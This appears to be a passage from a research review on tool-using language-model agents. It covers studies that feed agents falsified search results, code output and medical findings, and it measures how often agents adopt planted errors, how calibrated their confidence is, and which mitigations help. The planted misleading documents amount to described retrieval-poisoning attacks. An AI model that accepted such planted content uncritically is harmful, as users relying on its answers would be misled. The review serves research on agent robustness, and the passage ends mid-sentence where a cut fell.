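Comparing a corrupted tool with no evidence at all is more useful than comparing it with a working tool, because it shows whether the agent has only lost the benefit of its tool or would have been better off without it. Zhang, Wan and colleagues (2026) made this comparison in *Don't Blindly Trust It*. They kept the agent's prompt, available actions and eight-step limit the same, and changed only whether the tool returned correct evidence, misleading evidence or nothing useful. A separate closed-book prompt would have been a less exact baseline, because the agent loop itself can help or hinder a model.

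| Task and model | Correct evidence | No evidence | Misleading evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions, Qwen2.5-7B | 44.8 | 22.3 | 4.7 |
| Multi-step questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 39.1 | 2.9 | 0.1 |
| Multi-step questions, GPT-4o | 65.8 | 52.7 | 2.8 |
| Fact-checking, Qwen2.5-7B | 84.2 | 67.1 | 11.0 |
| Arithmetic with a calculator, Qwen2.5-7B | 83.0 | 52.0 | 14.0 |

The scores for multi-step questions are F1, which measures the word overlap between an answer and the correct one on a scale of 0 to 100. The other scores are percentages of correct answers. In every row, scores were lower with misleading evidence than with no evidence.

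The no-evidence baseline also helps estimate how unreliable a tool must be before it does more harm than good. If a tool returns only misleading evidence for a share w of questions and only correct evidence for the rest, Qwen2.5-7B's expected score on the multi-step questions is 44.8(1 − w) + 4.7w. This falls below its no-evidence score of 22.3 when w is above 56%. The threshold for GPT-4o is 21% because it can answer more questions without evidence, so correct evidence raises its score less and misleading evidence can lower it more.

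The very low scores probably don't all come from agents accepting false information. The misleading passages in the table's first three rows were off-target text, which doesn't necessarily suggest a particular wrong answer. GPT-4o took 7.81 of its 8 permitted steps on average, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as floundering. An agent that searches until its steps run out is misusing its tool, but differently from one that adopts a wrong answer. The override rate avoids this ambiguity by counting only answers that repeat the planted error. When Zhang and colleagues replaced the off-target text with misleading pages on related topics, Qwen2.5-7B scored 9.5, still well below 22.3.

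Most of the damage disappeared if correct evidence arrived later. Qwen2.5-7B lost 5.7 points, scoring 39.1, when only the first search returned a misleading page, but lost 40.1 points when every search did. In another test, however, replacing only the first result with a misleading one caused a large share of the total damage to Qwen2.5-7B, while GPT-4o was much more robust. The two tests used different misleading passages and measures of success, which may explain why they disagree.

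An agent's tone was a poor guide to whether it would recover from misleading evidence. Qwen2.5-7B used more hedging language in its first step on questions it later got wrong, but it still followed the misleading evidence.

Rejecting bad evidence also helps only if the model can answer correctly without it. Zhang and colleagues added a filter that ran each search twice and discarded the result if the two versions differed too much. When half of the evidence was corrupted, the filter raised Qwen2.5-7B's success rate by 26.7 points on the 60 questions the model had answered correctly with no evidence. The filter made no significant difference on the other 240.

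A model that performs well on its own can still be misled by a faulty tool. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) describes a pilot in which four models of different strength, including Claude Sonnet 5, read medical images with the help of an analysis tool. When the tool reported false findings, all four models became less accurate than they were without it. From the weakest model to the strongest, accuracy fell by 75.0, 35.3, 15.0 and 5.6 percentage points, from unaided baselines of 90.0%, 82.4%, 75.0% and 72.2%. The weaker models had both higher unaided accuracy and larger falls.

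Only the two largest falls were statistically significant. Such tests can overstate resistance to wrong results by counting cases where the model never called the tool. In the pilot, Sonnet 5 made errors in 20.0% of its 15 eligible cases, but in 37.5% of the 8 where it called the tool.

Stronger models are not always more resistant to wrong tool results, either. In *When the Tool Decides* (2026), agents could consult a graph neural network, a program that classifies items partly by their links to other items. The agents adopted almost all of its output, and those built on stronger language models adopted even more of it. Stronger agents lost at least as much by deferring, because they ignored better alternatives of their own.

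### One false page among true ones

Research agents run many searches before they answer, so a single false page should matter less to them. *DRNOISE* (2026) tests this with 100 questions, such as which supplier held a current safety certificate on a certain date and delivered all its March shipments on time. Two separate chains of records lead to the right answer, but no single document states it. The second condition adds one ordinary-looking document that directly states a wrong answer.

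| Model | Accuracy without the false document | Accuracy with it | Switched to the false answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 96.3% | 26.0% | 72.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 88.7% | 1.0% | 98.1% |
| MiMo v2.5 | 82.0% | 1.0% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 81.7% | 15.7% | 80.4% |

The last column covers only questions that a model answered correctly without the false document, so it is close to an override rate. It differs in that the document displaced an answer the agent could work out from its sources rather than one it remembered.

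GPT-5.4 gathered less evidence when the false document was present. It made 4.5 searches on average instead of 7.1, and it found a complete chain of records on 16 of the 100 questions instead of 45. It still retrieved at least one true record on every question. When the researchers put all the records in the prompt with the false document, GPT-5.4 answered 91 questions correctly. It could weigh the evidence well when it had all of it, but as an agent it usually stopped searching too soon.

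The benchmark makes the true answer harder to find than the false one. When one document stated the correct answer outright, GPT-5.4 switched to the false answer on 35.8% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, compared with 84.0% in the matching baseline run. It also switched less often when the false document appeared to be a hedged, anonymous forum post (54.3%) than when it appeared to be a trade review (84.0%) or an official audit (82.7%).

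Commercial research products are also vulnerable. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) exposed two open research agents, each run with three language models, and Google's Gemini Deep Research to one misleading document at a time. On average, the share of final reports that endorsed the false conclusion rose from 0% to 54.7%. Ranking the document higher in the search results or adding more misleading documents had little extra effect.

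Models can also over-rely on tools by searching when they could answer without searching. *The Web Tool Trap* (Guo, Nie and colleagues, 2026) measured how often ten models did this on 1,500 questions, and how often they accepted false content they retrieved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet did best, searching unnecessarily on 24.8% of questions and accepting false content in 28.0% of the cases where it retrieved some. Llama 3.1 70B did worst, at 52.9% and 67.7%. The two rates have a correlation of 0.99 across the ten models, so models that searched unnecessarily more often also tended to accept false content more often. With so few models, this may simply reflect general ability. The three-page paper attributes the acceptance of false content to models mistaking fluency for correctness, but it reports no experiment that isolates this cause.

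### When deferring is reasonable

These agents are arguably behaving sensibly, because Python interpreters almost never get a sum wrong and search engines usually return accurate pages. If nothing about a result suggests a fault, an agent should usually accept it. This otherwise good policy fails when an experimenter secretly corrupts the result.

The averages support this. In follow-up tests by Yang and colleagues, six models averaged 94.2% accuracy with correct search results and about 53% on their own. Even if every corrupted result led to a wrong answer, searching would be more accurate than not searching unless more than 44% of results were corrupted. For the code executor, the threshold is about 14%, far above the error rate of any real interpreter. An agent that had to trust these tools either always or never should always trust them.

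But an agent can vary how readily it defers to a tool, for example according to how quickly the fact in question changes. A model should readily accept a newer answer from the web about who the current chancellor is, because its memory may be out of date, whereas its memory of the first animal to orbit the Earth cannot go out of date. If models deferred for this reason, we would expect them to keep their own answers much more often on permanent facts. The questions in the search test are labeled by how quickly their answers change, and Yang and colleagues report the results for plausible errors separately.

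| How quickly the answer changes | Adoption | Override |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 59.7% | 53.9% |
| Slowly | 66.1% | 53.6% |
| Fast | 76.6% | 56.1% |

Models adopted answers from corrupted search results more often when the correct answer was one that changes quickly, as expected if they rely on search for questions they can't answer alone. But on questions they could answer correctly without search, the speed of change made almost no difference. For example, all 14 models could correctly identify the animal as Laika, but several switched to Albert II after reading corrupted results.

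The average is flat, but individual models show opposite patterns. Gemini 3.7 Flash's override rate was higher on fast-changing facts (34.4%) than on permanent ones (17.4%), as one would hope. GPT-OSS-20B's was lower on fast-changing facts (50.0%) than on permanent ones (80.6%). Eight of the 14 models deferred more on fast-changing facts and six deferred less, including all four GPT models. The comparison is imperfect because a model may be unusually sure of the few fast-changing facts it gets right, but this can't explain why a model would defer more on facts that never change.

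Many of the corrupted results were also recognizably wrong from their content, such as a number given as the name of a chancellor, or a negative value for the logarithm of 637.1 to base 2.5. Models rejected most of these errors, so they do check results to some extent. The objection is also weak for the Qwen runs in which the model's reasoning contained the correct value, because the model had evidence against the tool and did not act on it.

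Agents respond far more reliably to an error message than to a wrong value. In *Loud Failures, Quiet Failures*, Kraishan (2026) gave six models from the Claude, DeepSeek and Qwen families multi-step tasks and introduced one fault into each task. Agents treated the result as a problem in 91.3% of trials when the tool returned an explicit error, but in only 58.8% when it returned a plausible wrong value, such as a number 20–60% too high or too low. They also reported problems in 26.8% of trials where the tool had worked, so the 58.8% figure overstates how often they detected the fault. Versions of the models that reasoned before acting noticed faults less often than the ordinary versions, by 9.3 percentage points, though they changed their next action more often.

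Real tools can fail without an error message. In *SilentProbe*, Ye and Dang (2026) describe a commercial database that filters records by seniority and company size. A correctly written query for vice-presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees found 28,417 records. Writing "51-200" instead of "51,200" gave 160,884, the same number as with no size filter. Writing "vice_president" instead of "vp" gave zero. The database reported success every time, so an agent couldn't tell an ignored filter or an unrecognized word from a true answer without further checks. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which measured such failures in 15 real services, proposes checks such as confirming that the number of records that meet a condition plus the number that don't equals the total.

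Naturally occurring errors may do less harm than planted ones, which researchers often design to be convincing. In *ToolGate* (2026), an agent based on Qwen3-VL-30B, a model that interprets images, had to commit to an answer immediately before and after each tool call. In 309 cases, the agent's earlier answer was right and the tool's output was wrong, and the agent switched to a wrong answer in 43 of them (13.9%). This figure is uncertain because two automated rounds of labeling disagreed in 35% of cases about whether an output was correct or could be checked at all.

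## Confidence reported after using search and other tools

An agent that sometimes accepts false results can still be well calibrated if its confidence in its answers after a search matches how often those answers are right. Good closed-book calibration doesn't guarantee this, because after a search the model has to judge its evidence as well as its memory.

### An early test with articles and hints

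*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022) examined how a model's confidence responds to material in the prompt. The researchers gave a 52-billion-parameter model an extra output that estimates, before the model answers, how likely it is to answer correctly. They sampled 30 answers to each question in TriviaQA, a large trivia dataset, and trained the output to match the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, the estimates were very well calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.864.

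The training questions came without documents, but the estimate still responded sensibly when documents were added. For a question asking which state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article on the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame was placed before the question. Relevant articles also raised the average estimate across TriviaQA, and shorter articles raised it more, presumably because the answer is easier to find in them.

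The researchers then added hints to school mathematics problems. Longer excerpts from a correct solution generally raised the estimate further. Wrong hints, taken from the model's own failed solutions, produced lower estimates than correct hints did but still partly fooled the model. Hints that belonged to a different problem lowered the estimate. So the model had some ability to tell helpful hints from misleading ones, but these results show only the direction of the changes in its estimates, not whether they matched the changes in accuracy.

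Calibration also transferred poorly to new tasks. A confidence estimator trained only on trivia was mostly underconfident on other tasks. After training on three more kinds of task, it became overconfident on the mathematics problems, which it had still not been trained on.

### Search and code in the same model

Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared how two kinds of tool affected the stated confidence of one small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct. The model answered without tools, then with a prompt that let it use a tool, and finally after reinforcement learning that taught it to use the tool. The tool was search for two sets of factual questions and Python for three sets of mathematics problems. The confidence figures below are averages over the questions that all three versions got wrong.

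| Questions and tool | Accuracy: no tool | Prompted | Trained | Confidence when wrong: no tool | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, search | 15.5% | 34.3% | 43.1% | 87.9% | 90.1% | 94.8% |
| HotpotQA, search | 18.7% | 22.4% | 27.4% | 85.9% | 91.1% | 96.7% |
| AIME 2024, code | 12.2% | 4.4% | 18.2% | 96.8% | 91.5% | 86.8% |
| AIME 2025, code | 15.7% | 5.8% | 19.8% | 96.8% | 90.4% | 87.9% |
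| MATH-500, code | 63.4% | 48.6% | 77.0% | 97.1% | 91.3% | 89.0% |

Search made the model more confident in its wrong answers, and code made it less confident in them. Both differences between no tool and trained tool use were statistically significant.

However, the trained search agent was probably better calibrated overall on Natural Questions than the model without search, even though it was surer of the answers it got wrong. The agent's accuracy was nearly three times as high. If the model's average confidence without search was close to the 87.9% in the table, that model was about 72 points too confident overall. The trained agent's expected calibration error was 0.528, or about 53 points. On HotpotQA, where accuracy rose less, the same rough comparison gives 67 points without search and 70 with it.

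The prompted code agent had the opposite problem. On MATH-500, its confidence in wrong answers fell by 5.8 points, but its accuracy fell by 14.8, so its overall calibration may well have worsened. Trained code use improved both figures, but the trained agent's calibration error was still 0.692 on AIME 2024, a set of hard competition problems, compared with 0.151 on MATH-500.

### Noise and feedback

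Xuan and colleagues attribute the difference between the tools to the feedback they give. Faulty code often produces an error message, which gives the model a clear reason to lower its confidence. A search engine usually returns something whether or not it answers the question, and the model may treat whatever text it finds as support. The passages may also share words with the question without supporting the answer.

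They acknowledge that code can run without an error and still give a wrong result. Yang and colleagues' agents often adopted corrupted code output, which came without an error message, and Kraishan's agents noticed explicit errors far more often than plausible wrong values. These results suggest that visible failures make agents more careful, and that using code does little to protect them when a failure produces no error message. Neither study measured stated confidence, so the results support the feedback explanation only indirectly.

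The pilot study did not vary the feedback itself, for example by having the search engine return a message that it had found nothing useful. The study also used each tool for a different subject, and the model may express confidence differently in mathematics and in trivia.

Noise in the search results seems less important than the explanation implies. Xuan and colleagues later tested the trained search agent on the short factual questions in SimpleQA-verified. With a 2018 copy of Wikipedia, it answered 34.8% of them correctly and had a calibration error of 0.610. With a commercial web search service, which they describe as the noisier environment, it answered 76.2% correctly. At that accuracy, even an agent that is certain of every answer is overconfident by only 23.8 percentage points on average. The better search results therefore greatly improved the agent's calibration by making more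 of its answers right.

### Wrong answers and excess confidence

A high calibration error can mean that an agent's answers got worse or that it became too sure of them, and these problems need different remedies. Published scores are often enough to roughly separate the two. Average confidence is at most accuracy plus calibration error, and it equals that sum if the agent is overconfident in every confidence bin.

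In *BrowseComp-ZH*, Zhou, Leon and colleagues (2025) tested more than 20 systems on 289 Chinese questions designed to have answers that are hard to find by search but easy to check. The last column of the table is the sum of the first two.

| System | Accuracy | Calibration error | Highest possible average confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, closed-book | 23.2% | 59 points | 82% |
| DeepSeek-R1 with search | 7.6% | 65 points | 73% |
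| Doubao, standard search | 18.7% | 37 points | 56% |
| Doubao, deep search | 26.0% | 61 points | 87% |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 42.9% | 9 points | 52% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude from the DeepSeek results that search increases calibration error. If DeepSeek-R1 was overconfident throughout, as seems likely with errors this large, its average confidence fell by about 10 points when it could search, but its calibration error rose because its accuracy fell by nearly 16. Zhou and colleagues suggest that unreliable pages displaced better answers from the model's memory, but they did not test this. DeepSeek's search product also made only one round of searches, which was poorly suited to these questions.

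The two versions of ByteDance's Doubao look more like a case of excess confidence. Deep search was 7.3 points more accurate than standard search, but its calibration error was 24 points higher. OpenAI Deep Research had the highest accuracy and the lowest calibration error in the test, so extensive searching doesn't have to produce overconfidence. These are all products from early 2025, and their developers may have changed much more than the search tool between versions.

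*K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 300 questions about subjects such as Korean television and places. Native Korean speakers wrote and checked the questions, and each agent could make up to ten searches per question.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 45.7% | 31.9 points |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 30.7% | 37.9 points |
| GLM-5.1 | 30.7% | 27.1 points |
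| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 30.0% | 17.7 points |
| Gemma-4-31B | 23.3% | 23.7 points |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 12.0% | 47.9 points |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 11.3% | 56.6 points |

GPT-5.5 was the most accurate, but three less accurate models had lower calibration errors. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, GLM-5.1 and GPT-5.4-mini answered almost the same share of questions correctly, yet their calibration errors differed by up to 20 points, so the differences must come mainly from how they expressed confidence. The main results don't include closed-book scores, so they don't show whether searching improved or worsened any model's calibration.

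The effect of search on confidence probably depends on the subject. *TimeSeek* (2026), a study of forecasting agents, found that search helped consistently on questions about macroeconomics and sports but often had no effect or did harm on questions about politics, science and technology. It also cites earlier work by Lacombe and colleagues in which search improved calibration on general questions.

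### Confidence as a ranking

Even badly overconfident agents may be less sure of their wrong answers than of their right ones. *BrowseConf* (2025) tested this on BrowseComp, a set of very hard English search questions. When models reported 90–94% confidence, even the best model was right only 53.3% of the time. Yet answers below 70% confidence were almost never right, and those above 95% were right more than twice as often as the average answer. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) reports that three ways of asking agents for their confidence also produced numbers that were too high to use as probabilities but still useful for ranking.

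How well agents' confidence ranks correct answers above incorrect ones varies, and it has little to do with calibration error. *Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang et al.) reports a calibration error of 0.121 for agents' verbalized confidence on simple factual questions and 0.656 on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult expert questions on which the agents were far more overconfident. AUROC, which measures the ranking, was only slightly lower on the harder questions, at 0.614 compared with 0.655.

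In *DualStake*, Xu, Liang and colleagues (2026) report accuracy, overconfidence and ranking separately for one agent. They tested Qwen2.5-7B on eight sets of questions, with passages retrieved from Wikipedia. One version was trained with reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers, and they then applied temperature scaling to its confidence.

| Version | Accuracy | Calibration error | AUROC |
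|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 13.7% | 0.633 | 0.581 |
| Trained to answer correctly | 37.0% | 0.518 | 0.552 |
| Trained, with temperature scaling | 37.0% | 0.151 | 0.538 |

Training improved the agent's answers, and scaling removed most of its excess confidence. AUROC stayed close to chance, however, so neither change made the agent's confidence a useful guide to which answers were right. A user who saw only that calibration error fell from 0.633 to 0.151 might wrongly conclude that the final agent was less confident when its answers were wrong.

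Xu, Liang and colleagues also compared the confidence their agents stated after each retrieval with the confidence they stated after answering. Across four versions of the model, confidence stated after the last retrieval had a lower calibration error than confidence stated after the answer, though on some versions the later confidence was slightly better at ranking correct answers above incorrect ones.

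They then took cases that one model had answered wrongly and replaced its activations at a single position with the average from cases it had answered correctly. Doing this at the end of the earlier confidence statement raised the final confidence digit by up to 0.363, compared with at most 0.073 at the end of the answer. The final confidence therefore seems to depend more on the agent's earlier judgment of its evidence than on a fresh check of the answer. The experiment's design may partly explain this, because an agent that isn't asked for its confidence during the search has no earlier number to repeat.

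### Answering before the evidence is sufficient

An agent also expresses confidence by deciding to stop searching and answer. *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?* measures this decision across 28,493 runs on seven sets of questions. GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each search result was clear and whether it was sufficient. The paper calls evidence good if it is both, partial if only one, and poor if neither.

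The agents were all based on Qwen2.5-7B, and four were trained to search with reinforcement learning. All four answered more often as the evidence improved. The trained agents' answers were correct 31.6% of the time with good evidence and 8.4% of the time without supporting evidence.

| Agent | Answered without ever having good evidence | Had good evidence but gave no answer |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 63.1% | 3.0% |
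| Untrained, with examples in the prompt | 51.1% | 2.4% |
| DeepResearcher | 46.1% | 4.8% |
| ReSearch | 40.6% | 4.7% |
| ASearcher | 34.3% | 4.4% |
| Search-R1 | 22.6% | 18.7% |

Training reduced premature answers, although Search-R1's rate was low partly because it failed to answer in many runs where it had good evidence. The paper gives two figures for how often trained agents answered before reaching sufficient evidence, an average of 35.3% of runs in the main results and 76.5% elsewhere, and does not explain the difference. The higher figure may cover only runs that never reached good evidence. The two figures would then be consistent if such runs made up about 46% of the total.

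Requiring good evidence before every answer is a strict standard, since a model that already knows the answer may reasonably give it after a poor search. The researchers limited this problem by removing questions that agents could answer without searching. GPT-4.1-mini judged each result against the agent's search query rather than the original question, so on a question with several steps, a result could fully answer the latest query and still leave the original question unanswered. This may partly explain why even answers with good evidence were wrong about two thirds of the time.

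### Correcting an earlier mistake

A confident wrong answer can also affect what a model does with later evidence. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) collected questions that each of four open models got wrong closed-book. They put the model's wrong answer back into the conversation, along with passages on the topic that either contained the right answer or did not. The first two numeric columns show how much the wrong answer reduced accuracy when the passages contained the right one. The last column shows how often the model declined to answer when the passages lacked the right answer, averaged over all versions of the conversation.

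| Model | Earlier reply states the wrong answer | User insists on the wrong answer | Declined without the right passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 0.0 points | −3.5 points | 41.8% |
| Gemma-4-31B | −1.1 points | −2.4 points | 57.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | −2.0 points | −12.6 points | 31.9% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano-30B-A3B | −16.1 points | −32.9 points | 0.6% |

Three of the models nearly always corrected themselves when the context contained the right answer, unless a user insisted on the wrong one. Nemotron often failed to correct itself, and it almost never declined to answer when it lacked the evidence. Even with the right passages supplied, it repeated the wrong answer in 27.5% of replies if the earlier reply had stated it flatly, compared with 7.5% if the earlier reply had presented it as an uncertain guess. The study did not ask for numerical confidence, but this result shows that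 unwarranted certainty in a first answer can make a later correction less likely.

The models also lost accuracy in different ways. Without the user's claim, gpt-oss-120b answered 468 questions correctly from the passages. When it had the same passages but the user insisted on a false claim, it declined to answer 34 of those questions and adopted the wrong answer on 19. A score that counts only correct answers would treat these alike, although declining does much less harm than agreeing with a false claim.

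Qwen3.5 and Nemotron then had to find the evidence themselves, which led to further failures. When the researchers put a page containing the answer at the top of the first search results, the models opened a decisive source in fewer than half of their runs. Returning 20 results per search instead of five raised the share of relevant pages found by 8.6 points but changed accuracy by 0.5 points, which is indistinguishable from no effect.

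Supplying the decisive passage directly worked much better, raising accuracy by 51.0 points for Qwen3.5 and 22.4 points for Nemotron compared with an unhelpful passage. But in 19 of the 51 runs where Nemotron had the decisive passage from the start, it kept searching until it reached its limit of 20 rounds and returned no answer. It was right in 21 of the 26 runs where it gave a readable answer.

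## Methods that make models weight evidence by reliability

Attempts to change how a model uses evidence also help show why it weights evidence poorly. If a model can weigh a doubtful result but rarely does, instructing it to do so should be enough. If it can't identify which results are doubtful, labeling each result's reliability should help. If neither has much effect, the model probably can't combine a source's reliability with its own uncertainty, and would need training or an external program to do so.

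### Instructions and labels

Yang and colleagues tried instructions, labels and training on the agents whose tools they had corrupted. They wrote three instructions and added each in turn to the prompts of six models. "Compare" was an instruction to check tool results against the model's own knowledge and the constraints of the task, "Verify" to investigate conflicting results with more tool calls, and "Disclose" to report conflicts to the user and explain the basis for the answer. Each cell in the table gives accuracy when the tool was right, followed by the adoption rate when the tool returned a plausible error.

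| Tool | No instruction | Compare | Verify | Disclose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 94.2% / 75.4% | 90.9% / 67.6% | 94.2% / 70.0% | 93.3% / 72.0% |
| Sub-agent | 68.1% / 39.0% | 63.7% / 29.3% | 69.9% / 35.2% | 66.4% / 38.0% |
| Code executor | 99.8% / 40.2% | 100.0% / 31.2% | 99.9% / 30.4% | 99.9% / 38.6% |

The verification instruction reduced adoption with every tool and did not reduce accuracy. The researchers corrupted every call, so a second search led back to the same wrong answer. The instruction would probably help more with a tool that fails only occasionally.

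The comparison instruction reduced adoption more in search, but it also made the models reject some correct results. Even if every avoided error had become a right answer, the instruction would have improved overall accuracy only if more than about 30% of search results were wrong.

The researchers then labelled the wrong search results by reliability and told the models to take the labels into account. Average adoption of the reported answer was 70.3% when the label was "Low" and 74.9% when it was "High". With numerical labels, adoption was 71.5% at a reliability of 0.10 and 73.7% at 0.95. Under Bayes' rule, raising reliability from 0.10 to 0.95 should multiply the odds in favour of the reported answer by 171, but adoption rose by only 2.2 percentage points.

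GPT-OSS-20B accounts for a good part of the apparent benefit. Its adoption rate fell by 7 to 15 points under every label, including "High" and 0.95, so it was probably reacting to the instruction. The other five models' average adoption rate was 74.2% without a label, 70.9% with "Low" and 74.9% with "High". All six models adopted wrong results less often under "Low" than under "High", so the label's value had some effect. But Yang and colleagues did not test the labels on correct results, so we don't know how many right answers models would lose if a correct result were mistakenly labeled "Low".

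### Training and steering against wrong results

Yang and colleagues also trained three open models on factual questions with invented search results. They used several standard methods:

- Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate examples. One version used successful runs with correct results, and a "recovery" version added runs in which the agent had resisted a wrong result.
- Preference training (direct preference optimization) uses pairs of responses to the same wrong result and favours the one that resists it.
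- Reinforcement learning lets the model make its own attempts and rewards right answers, whether the search result was correct or corrupted.

The table again gives accuracy with correct results, then adoption of wrong ones.

| Model | Untrained | Fine-tuned with recovery examples | Preference training | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 92.8% / 83.1% | 90.7% / 78.6% | 91.1% / 78.4% | 92.1% / 80.6% |
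| GPT-OSS-20B | 94.5% / 68.8% | 85.6% / 78.6% | 93.8% / 67.4% | 94.7% / 71.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 95.5% / 67.2% | 91.9% / 71.6% | 95.2% / 66.1% | 95.5% / 68.1% |

Preference training was the only method that lowered adoption of wrong results in all three models, and its largest improvement was 4.7 points. Training on examples of resistance made two of the models more likely to adopt wrong results. The training runs were small, so the methods might still work at a larger scale, but the results suggest that showing a model some examples of resistance isn't enough to teach it to resist planted errors.

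Steering changes a model's internal activations while it writes. As described earlier, these models' activations differed clearly after correct and corrupted code output. Yang and colleagues averaged this difference and added multiples of it to the activations while the models worked on new problems. At a moderate strength, Qwen3-30B adopted fewer wrong outputs, solved more problems when the output was wrong, and did as well as before when it was right. GPT-OSS-20B and Gemma-4-31B also adopted fewer wrong outputs, but their accuracy didn't improve similarly, so rejecting a wrong output didn't always lead to the right answer. At the highest strength, all three models lost accuracy on problems where the tool was working.

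### Estimating reliability from agreement

A program outside the model can do the weighting instead. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Estimation of Source Reliability*, built a system called RA-RAG that estimates how reliable each source is from how often it agrees with the others. The estimation works like this:

1. Write a set of test questions about facts that the sources cover. Nobody needs to know the right answers.
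2. For each question and each source, retrieve passages from that source alone and have a language model answer from them. If the passages don't support the answer, replace it with "I don't know".
3. Group together answers that mean the same thing, and give every source a weight of 1.
4. For each question, add up the weights behind each answer and treat the answer with the highest total as correct for now.
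5. For each source, calculate w, the share of its answers that match these provisional ones, leaving out every "I don't know".
6. Change each source's weight to Nw − 1, where N is the number of sources, and go back to step 4. Stop when the weights settle or after a fixed number of rounds.

Suppose there are five sources and five questions. In the table, R is the right answer to a question, and X, Y and Z are different wrong answers.

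| Question | A | B | C | D | E | First vote | Second vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | R | R | R | X | Y | R | R |
| 2 | R | R | X | R | Y | R | R |
| 3 | R | R | X | Y | R | R | R |
| 4 | R | R | X | Y | Z | R | R |
| 5 | R | R | X | X | X | X | R |

The first vote gets question 5 wrong because the three poor sources all happen to answer X instead of R. Sources A and B match four of the five provisional answers, so w is 0.8 and their weight becomes 5 × 0.8 − 1 = 3. The other three match two of five and get a weight of 1. In the second vote on question 5, R wins with a total of 6 to X's 3, which corrects the answer. A and B now match all five answers and get a weight of 4, while the others match one of five and get a weight of 0. Another round changes nothing, and the estimates of w equal the sources' true accuracy on these questions.

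RA-RAG can correct for differences in source quality only if the sources' errors are mostly independent, because it can't detect a majority that shares the same mistakes. If C, D and E had copied the same wrong answer to every question, the first vote would have given them a reliability of 100% and A and B a reliability of zero. Later rounds would not have changed these estimates.

For each question, RA-RAG goes through the sources from most to least reliable until it has four with a relevant answer, then takes a vote weighted by estimated reliability. In one example from Hwang and colleagues, two of six sources gave November 2018 as the return date of a television series, and one gave the correct date, November 2017. The first two had estimated reliabilities of 0.26 and 0.32 and weights of 0.56 and 0.92. The third had an estimated reliability of 0.89 and a weight of 4.34, so its answer won.

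The formula Nw − 1 gives very reliable sources less weight than Bayes' rule would. Suppose there are nine sources and nine equally likely answers, and each source's mistakes are spread evenly over the wrong answers. Two sources that are right 60% of the time agree on one answer, and a source that is right 99% of the time gives another. RA-RAG's totals are 8.8 for the first answer and 7.9 for the second, so it chooses the first. Under Bayes' rule, the second is 5.5 times as probable.

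In simulations with sources of varying accuracy, RA-RAG did about as well as a version given the sources' true reliabilities. It also did much better than a simple majority vote when more than four of nine sources were right only 10% of the time.

Hwang and colleagues then tested the estimation method on real claims by two politicians and a social media account, cross-checking each claim against Google News. They compared the results with fact-checkers' verdicts for the politicians and with their own checks for the account.

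| Source | Estimated reliability | Measured reliability | Claims judged correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politician A | 0.175 | 0.165 | 94.9% |
| Politician B | 0.539 | 0.606 | 93.2% |
| Social media account | 0.660 | 0.738 | 79.5% |

These estimates are good, but widely reported political claims are easy to cross-check. A news search may return articles by the fact-checkers themselves.

RA-RAG changes which answer is chosen but doesn't report a calibrated confidence. It weighs the sources against one another and leaves the model's closed-book answer out of the vote, so it doesn't determine whether the model should rely on any source over its own memory.

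### Controlling the risk of a whole run

Another kind of outside program determines whether to release the answer, without changing it. *ToolChain-CRC* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) applies conformal risk control to an agent's entire run, including its searches and tool calls. Conformal risk control is a statistical method that uses past cases to choose a threshold that keeps the expected loss below a set level.

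Each step receives a risk score between 0 and 1, for example from a program that checks whether a passage supports the answer. The scores combine into one score for the run:

S = 1 − (1 − S₁)(1 − S₂)…(1 − S_T)

Three steps with risks of 0.10, 0.20 and 0.05 give a combined risk S of 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.95, or about 0.32. The system accepts the run if S is no higher than a threshold λ. Otherwise it searches again, declines to answer or asks a person.

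To choose λ, the developer collects n past runs and finds out which of them contained a failure. The rule picks the highest λ for which

(1 + number of failed runs accepted) / (n + 1) ≤ α

where α is the risk the developer will tolerate. With 99 past runs and α = 0.08, λ can let through at most seven failures. If future runs resemble the past ones in the statistical sense that their order carries no information (exchangeability), the expected rate of accepted failures stays within α, apart from a small error because λ comes from a finite list. The steps within a run can depend on one another in any way.

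The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because α limits accepted failures as a share of all runs, not of accepted runs. If the system intervenes in 60% of runs and accepts the rest, a limit of 8% would allow one in five accepted runs to contain a failure.

In one test, Opoku and Banahene built a scripted question-answering pipeline and added distracting passages to make retrieval harder. When the threshold used only a score for the final answer, 12.2% of runs failed but were accepted. Scoring the whole run cut this to 1.0%, with almost the same intervention rate (58.1% compared with 58.8%). So the steps contained warning signs that the final answer did not. But the added passages were off-topic, and a scorer that checks for support would probably rate a relevant false page as safe.

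### Training the reported confidence

Li and colleagues developed SuffiCE to make a model's confidence follow the evidence. The method trains the model to predict whether its current evidence is enough, using many versions of the same question, each with different evidence.

For each version, a fixed copy of the model answers ten times. The share of right answers, p̂, becomes the target. A second copy then sees the same question and evidence and chooses between the letter A, for answering now, and S, for seeking more information. Its confidence c is the probability it gives to A out of the two. Training minimizes

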